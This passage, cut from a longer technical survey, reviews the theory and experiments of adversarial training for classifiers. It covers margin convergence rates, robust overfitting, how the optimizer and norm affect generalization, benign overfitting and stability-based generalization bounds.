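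These experiments do not test the KKT theorem. They use the squared error, which the networks can minimize with finite parameters, so the parameter norm need not grow without limit. The networks contain GELU activations, and some have normalization layers, so they are not homogeneous. The experiments also do not measure robust margins or parameter direction.

### Faster methods

Training with a constant step size is slow because the gradient of the exponential loss shrinks along with the loss. Dividing each step by the current loss compensates for this. For a linear classifier with inputs of norm at most one, the gradient divided by the loss has a length between the largest robust margin and about one, so every step adds a comparable amount to the weights. The norm of the weights therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ instead of $\log T$. The gap between the smoothed margin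 and the true margin is at most $\log n$ divided by this norm, so it also shrinks much faster.

*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence rates for this kind of adversarial training. It treats training as a game in which one player chooses the weights, another decides how much each example counts, and one player per example chooses its perturbation. Each player follows an online learning algorithm, and the convergence rates come from bounds on how much better the players could have done in hindsight. The table shows how fast the gap to the largest robust margin closes for linear classifiers trained on the exponential loss. Nesterov acceleration adds a form of momentum to gradient descent.

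| Attack norm | Step divided by the loss | With Nesterov acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_s$ with $1<s\le2$ | $\log n/T$ | $\log n/T^2$ |
| $\ell_s$ with $2<s<\infty$ | No rate given | $\log n/T$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Not covered | Not covered |

Getting ten times closer to the limit takes ten times as many steps at a rate of $1/T$, and about three times as many at a rate of $1/T^2$. The previous best rates for adversarial training were $1/\sqrt T$ for $\ell_2$ attacks and $1/\log T$ for other norms. The new rates apply to the margin, while the direction of the weights converges at roughly the square root of those rates. The constants depend on the input dimension, except for $\ell_2$ attacks.

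The theorems require a small perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. For $\ell_2$ attacks, $\varepsilon$ must be less than half the clean margin, or at most a third of it with acceleration, although the data stay separable for every $\varepsilon$ below the full margin. The analysis does not cover the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which is the most common in practice.

For deep networks, the evidence for faster schedules is experimental. With a constant learning rate, the loss falls roughly like $1/t$, so Lyu and Li could not have reached their extremely small clean losses without raising the learning rate during training. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* warns that very large steps can overshoot in a nonlinear network and permanently switch off ReLU neurons. It also warns that accelerated methods may not lead to the same classifier as gradient descent.

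## Does robustness on the training points carry over to new inputs?

The KKT theorem does not guarantee robustness on new inputs. The robust-margin problem constrains the network's outputs only at points within distance $\varepsilon$ of a training example, and in high dimensions a new input is usually farther than that from every training example. The network's robustness at such an input depends on the data and on which feasible network results from training.

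A classifier can satisfy the constraints on the training points without being robust on new inputs. Li and Li (2023) describe an example in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Their classifier returns each training example's label inside the ball around that example, and everywhere else it copies an ordinary classifier that is accurate but easy to fool. It has zero robust training error and low clean test error, but an attacker can still fool it on a constant fraction of new inputs.

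For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, a ReLU network can approximate this classifier with about $nd$ more parameters than the ordinary one, up to logarithmic factors. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. Robustness on new inputs can require far more parameters. Li and Li proved that for some distributions with well-separated classes, the number required is exponential in $d$, even though a small network classifies the clean inputs almost perfectly.

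A homogeneous network that computed the memorizing classifier would satisfy the robust-margin constraints after rescaling. The stationarity condition might exclude such a network, but the convergence theorem does not show this.

### Robust overfitting

In practice, robustness on new inputs often gets worse late in adversarial training while robustness on the training set keeps improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this robust overfitting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the error under attack on test images reached its minimum of 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%. The same happened on other datasets and with $\ell_2$ attacks:

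| Dataset | Attack radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are biased slightly low, because each is the minimum test error over all epochs. The network still withstands PGD on the training images, unlike in catastrophic overfitting.

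Rice and colleagues found that early stopping worked as well as most proposed improvements to adversarial training. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the 43.4% error reported for TRADES, a popular method that balances clean and robust errors, and TRADES got worse when training continued. Smoother learning rate schedules, weight penalties, data augmentation and different network sizes did not remove the overfitting. Only additional unlabeled data beat early stopping, and only at some epochs.

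Recent experiments still show robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* finds that on CIFAR-10 it is mild at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 and more severe at larger radii, up to 8/255. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains networks against attacks in several norms. After 10 to 15 epochs, networks trained with Muon classified about 40–44% of images correctly under all the attacks, compared with 25–35% for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. But several Muon runs later overfitted too, and the paper recommends using robust accuracy on held-out images to decide when to stop training.

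Late training mainly reduces the network's accuracy on perturbed test images rather than on the original ones. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines images that a network classified robustly at its best epoch but not at its last. The final network still classified most of them correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them dropped sharply as the perturbation grew.

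More data and newer training methods can reduce the gap between training and test robustness. With 50,000 synthetic images added to CIFAR-100, the method in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) had a gap of 2.51 percentage points, compared with 14.32 for an earlier method. A small gap does not show that a network is robust, since a network that guesses at random has no gap. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses up to 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and reports that adding more remains important.

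These results are consistent with the KKT theorem, which does not cover test inputs, but they show that a rising robust margin on the training set is not a reason to keep training.

### Which norm generalizes better?

For linear classifiers, theory can say more, because the optimizer and the architecture determine which norm training minimizes. Tsilivis and colleagues bounded the robust test error of the resulting classifiers under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. They assume that some linear classifier $w^\star$ labels every allowed perturbation correctly. Take $w^\star$ scaled so that its output margins on the perturbed data are at least one. With probability at least $1-p$, the robust test error of the classifier with the largest robust margin is then at most

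$$\frac{B}{2\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/p)}{2n}},$$

where $B$ depends on the norm in which training maximizes the margin:

$$B_1=\|w^\star\|_1\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\log(2d)}+\varepsilon\Big),\qquad B_2=\|w^\star\|_2\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\Big).$$

The proof measures how well the allowed classifiers could fit random labels. An $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers every output margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which a limit on $\|w\|_1$ controls directly. If only $\|w\|_2$ is limited, $\|w\|_1$ can be up to $\sqrt d$ times as large as $\|w\|_2$, which gives the factor $\sqrt d$ in $B_2$.

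Whether the factor matters depends on how many coordinates are nonzero. The table gives the values of both expressions in 512 dimensions, where sparse vectors have 4 nonzero coordinates, dense vectors have 512, and every nonzero coordinate has size 1. Rescaling $w^\star$ multiplies both entries in a row by the same number, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

| $w^\star$ | Inputs | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
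|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | 14.9 + 4ε | 4 + 45.3ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 14.9 + 4ε | 45.3 + 45.3ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 1,906 + 512ε | 45.3 + 512ε |
| Dense | Dense | 1,906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |

When both $w^\star$ and the inputs are sparse, the $\ell_2$ bound is smaller without an attack, but the $\ell_1$ bound is smaller once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.26. Gradient descent on a plain linear classifier selects a small $\ell_2$ norm, so it incurs a penalty that grows with both the attack strength and the dimension. When $w^\star$ is dense and the inputs are sparse, the $\ell_2$ bound is smaller for every $\varepsilon$, so matching the norm to the attack is not always best.

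These are upper bounds, so the true errors could compare differently. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the errors exactly for Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the number of examples and the dimension grow in a fixed ratio. They trained linear classifiers with an explicit penalty on a chosen norm, and split the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right when clean but wrong when attacked.

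The boundary error depends on the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. For a Gaussian input with independent coordinates of variance one, the output $\langle w,x\rangle$ has standard deviation $\|w\|_2$, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ moves it by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Suppose $d=512$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and the classifier equals the true labeling rule, so its clean error is zero. The attack then succeeds on about 3% of inputs if only four weights are nonzero and those four are equal, and on about 35% if all 512 weights are equal.

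A sparse classifier thus has a smaller boundary error, but its clean error may be larger if the true rule is dense. Vilucchio and colleagues found that penalizing the dual of the attack's norm ($\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack) can considerably improve both accuracy and robustness. When training data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the attack gets stronger.

### Experiments with different optimizers and architectures

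Tsilivis and colleagues tested their predictions on synthetic data in 512 dimensions with 64 to 1,024 training examples. For each dataset, they ran coordinate descent on the clean examples to find the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius at which a linear classifier could still separate the data. They then trained against attacks with smaller radii, using gradient descent, coordinate descent, and gradient descent on a diagonal linear network. The last two favour solutions with a small $\ell_1$ norm.

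With dense inputs and a dense $w^\star$, the three methods generalized about equally well in clean training. In adversarial training with few examples, the gap between training and test robustness was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for the methods that favour a small $\ell_1$ norm. This difference does not follow from the bounds, since $B_1$ is never smaller than $B_2$ for dense data. With dense inputs and only four nonzero weights in $w^\star$, the $\ell_1$ methods were already better in clean training, and their advantage grew under attack. With sparse inputs and a dense $w^\star$, coordinate descent had no advantage in some cases, as the bounds suggest.

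The neural network experiments compared gradient descent with sign gradient descent, which favours a small $\ell_\infty$ norm of the parameters. In one experiment, two-layer ReLU networks without biases learned to tell handwritten 2s from 7s using 250 training images. Without an attack, the two optimizers gave similar test accuracy. Under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign gradient descent scored 4.11 percentage points higher on test images, averaged over three runs.

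The networks trained with gradient descent also showed robust overfitting, while those trained with sign gradient descent did not. These networks are homogeneous and fitted all the attacked training images, so this experiment is closer to the setting of the KKT theorem than the experiments on large image classifiers are. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias may take effect late in training and then help or harm robustness, depending on the optimizer, but they did not test this explanation separately.

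The ranking reversed for convolutional networks with biases, trained on all ten digits. Gradient descent gave better robust test accuracy, and its advantage grew with fewer training images and stronger attacks. The better optimizer can therefore depend on the architecture, as it does for linear classifiers. No theorem predicts which optimizer is better for these networks, because the parameter norm alone does not determine how the output changes around new inputs.

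### When fitting noisy labels does no harm

In benign overfitting, a network fits every training example, including mislabeled ones, and still classifies new inputs nearly as well as possible. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that this can also happen in adversarial training. Each input in their data is $x=y\mu+\xi$, where $\mu$ is a fixed signal and $\xi$ is random noise with independent coordinates. A small fraction $\beta$ of the labels is wrong.

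They train the hidden layer of a two-layer network against the exact worst $\ell_2$ perturbation. The robust training loss becomes as small as desired, and the network withstands the attack on every training example, including the mislabeled ones. With high probability, the robust test error satisfies

$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\beta+2\exp\!\left(-c\,\|\mu\|^2\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\right),$$

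provided that the inner bracket is not negative. Here $C$ is a constant, and $c$ depends only on the shape of the noise distribution. The rate of wrong labels, $\beta$, is unavoidable, so the second term measures the harm from overfitting and from the attack.

A linear classifier that adds up the training examples, $w=\sum_i y_ix_i$, shows why the noise does little harm. Suppose there are 100 examples in 100,000 dimensions, with $\|\mu\|=10$, noise of variance one per coordinate and 10 wrong labels. The signals sum to $80\mu$, while the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and give $w$ most of its length of about 3,260. For a mislabeled training example, the signal contributes about $-8{,}000$ to the output margin, but the example's own noise contributes about 100,000. The classifier therefore fits the wrong label, and the example is about 28 from the decision boundary.

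A new input shares the signal but not the noise. Its typical output margin is 8,000, which puts it about 2.5 from the boundary, so an attack of length 1 usually fails. The training examples are still more than ten times as robust. The calculation also explains the theorem's two main conditions. Fitting the wrong labels requires $d$ to be much larger than $n\|\mu\|^2$, and robustness on new inputs requires $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than about $\|\mu\|^2\sqrt{n/d}$. Together, these conditions limit the attack to a small fraction of the signal's length.

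The proof for neural networks bounds the test error by following the weights from step to step, without using the KKT conditions that hold at the limit. Its central lemma shows that the loss gradients of any two examples differ in size by at most a constant factor throughout training, so a few wrong labels cannot outweigh the rest. For homogeneous activations such as ReLU, the loss also falls below the threshold required by the convergence theorem, so both theories can describe the same network.

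Wang and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 examples, a tenth of them mislabeled. The robust training loss went to zero and the robust test error approached 10%, even in 1,000 dimensions, which is too few for the theorem because it requires $d > n^2$. They see no conflict with robust overfitting on images, since their theorem assumes a particular kind of data and a limited attack.

A newer analysis covers a transformer. In the data model of Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, one patch of each image contains one of two orthogonal signals of length $\|\mu\|$, which determines the label, and the other patches contain Gaussian noise. The network has one softmax attention layer and a fixed output layer, so it is not homogeneous. For a Euclidean attack of length $\varepsilon$ on each patch, they prove results for two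 ranges of radius:

- If $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\|\mu\|$ divided by a logarithmic factor, the attention layer learns to focus on the signal, much as in clean training.
- For larger $\varepsilon$, up to a constant fraction of $\|\mu\|$, the attack cancels this learning. Attention stays nearly uniform, and the transformer behaves like a linear classifier.

With enough training examples, the robust training loss reaches any chosen small value in both ranges, and the robust test error is exponentially small in the ratio of $(\|\mu\|-\varepsilon)^2$ to the noise variance. This proof also follows the training dynamics over a finite number of steps.

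Adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies transformers that receive labeled examples from Gaussian clusters as part of their input and must classify a new example. Except in a special case, the transformer that minimizes the adversarial risk on infinitely many examples has a clean error that exceeds the optimum by a fixed amount. This result applies to the minimizer for the whole distribution and does not cover KKT points for a finite training set.

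### Learning features that survive the attack

Adversarial training can also change which features a network learns. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, assume that each image consists of patches and each class has two features. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, while the non-robust feature is weak but appears in many, like a faint texture. An $\ell_\infty$ attack within the allowed radius $\varepsilon$ can erase the non-robust feature but not the robust one.

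The learner is a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU, which is cubic for small positive inputs. Write $A$ and $B$ for how strongly a filter responds to the robust and the non-robust feature. Early in clean training, each step changes them by approximately

$$\Delta A\propto A^2\sum_p\alpha_p^3,\qquad \Delta B\propto B^2\sum_p\beta_p^3,$$

where $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ are the strengths of the two features in the patches that contain them. In the simulation by Li and Li, one patch had a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches had non-robust features of strength 1. The sums are then 8 and 15, so the non-robust feature grows faster. Once the network can classify the images with it, the loss gradient shrinks and the robust feature stays weak. The trained network is accurate on clean inputs, but an attack fools it on nearly all of them.

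Adversarial training uses a single step along the raw input gradient, cut off at $\varepsilon$. At first the weights are so small that this step hardly changes the input, so the network starts to learn the non-robust feature as before. As the weights grow, the attack reaches full strength. With $\varepsilon=1.2$ in the simulation, it can erase features of strength 1 and reduce those of strength 2 to 0.8. The network then stops learning the non-robust feature and learns the robust one instead. Robust test accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then started to rise.

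Li and Li proved that after enough steps, the network withstands every allowed perturbation on the training examples and on nearly all new ones. They track $A$ and $B$ directly rather than using the KKT conditions. Lv and Zhu's theorem does not apply here, because the smoothed ReLU is not homogeneous and the attack depends on the scale of the weights until it reaches the cutoff. Li and Li's proof covers only two-layer networks and one-step attacks. In experiments on three image datasets, adversarial training likewise strengthened robust features and suppressed non-robust ones.

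Li and Li (2023) reached the opposite conclusion for similar data, in which each input has one patch with a meaningful signal among patches of noise. They proved that an adversarially trained two-layer convolutional network memorizes the training examples robustly and classifies new clean inputs well, but fails on new inputs that have been attacked. So even for two-layer networks on simple data, low adversarial training loss can occur with or without robustness on new inputs.

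### Stability bounds

Stability bounds limit the gap between training and test loss based on how much the trained network would change if one training example were replaced. In adversarial training, two nearly identical runs can diverge from each other more easily, because a small difference in parameters can lead to different perturbations of the same example.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, made this precise for exact attacks. Suppose that the loss is convex in the parameters and changes at a rate of at most $G$, and that its parameter gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of perturbation. For sufficiently small step sizes $\eta_t$, the expected gap is at most

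$$G\left(2H\varepsilon+\frac{2G}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t.$$

The $\varepsilon$ term arises because the perturbations in the two runs can differ by up to $2\varepsilon$, and it does not shrink as the number of examples grows. The bound grows with the perturbation radius and the number of steps $T$, which is consistent with robust overfitting and the benefit of early stopping. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) derives a bound with the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $T$ for training spread over a network of computers, again for convex losses.

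Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, obtained bounds on the generalization gap that can shrink like $1/n$. They measure how far the perturbation moves when the parameters change, which they call expansiveness. If expansiveness is bounded for the attack used in evaluation, the gap vanishes as the dataset grows. Expansiveness can be extremely large for PGD with sign steps, because a gradient coordinate that changes from $0.001$ to $-0.001$ can move the perturbation in that coordinate from $\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$. If this happens in all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image at a radius of 8/255, the perturbation moves a Euclidean distance of about 3.5. For this attack, their bound approaches a positive constant instead of zero.

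The sign function causes this problem because its output does not depend on the length of the gradient, which is also why the attack is scale-invariant. Any such function is discontinuous where the gradient is zero, unless it always returns the same perturbation. Tian and Mao proved that a whole family of attacks with normalized steps, including steps of fixed Euclidean length, has this problem.

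To test the role of the sign function, they replaced $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ with the smooth function $\tanh(\gamma g)$. With $\gamma=10^5$, where the smooth function is close to the sign function, robust overfitting appeared as usual on CIFAR-10. With $\gamma=10$, the test error under the smoothed attack did not rise late in training, but the resulting networks were vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on their training images. Part of the smaller gap therefore comes from training against a weaker attack rather than from greater robustness.

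The bounds are also too loose to predict the gap for neural networks. For nonconvex losses, the main factor in Tian and Mao's bound at least doubles with every step, so it exceeds $10^{30}$ after 100 steps. Xiao and colleagues' bound for convex losses grows more slowly, but it still grows without limit when the step size is constant. A network approaches a KKT point only as the number of steps goes to infinity, so neither bound constrains its test error in that limit.
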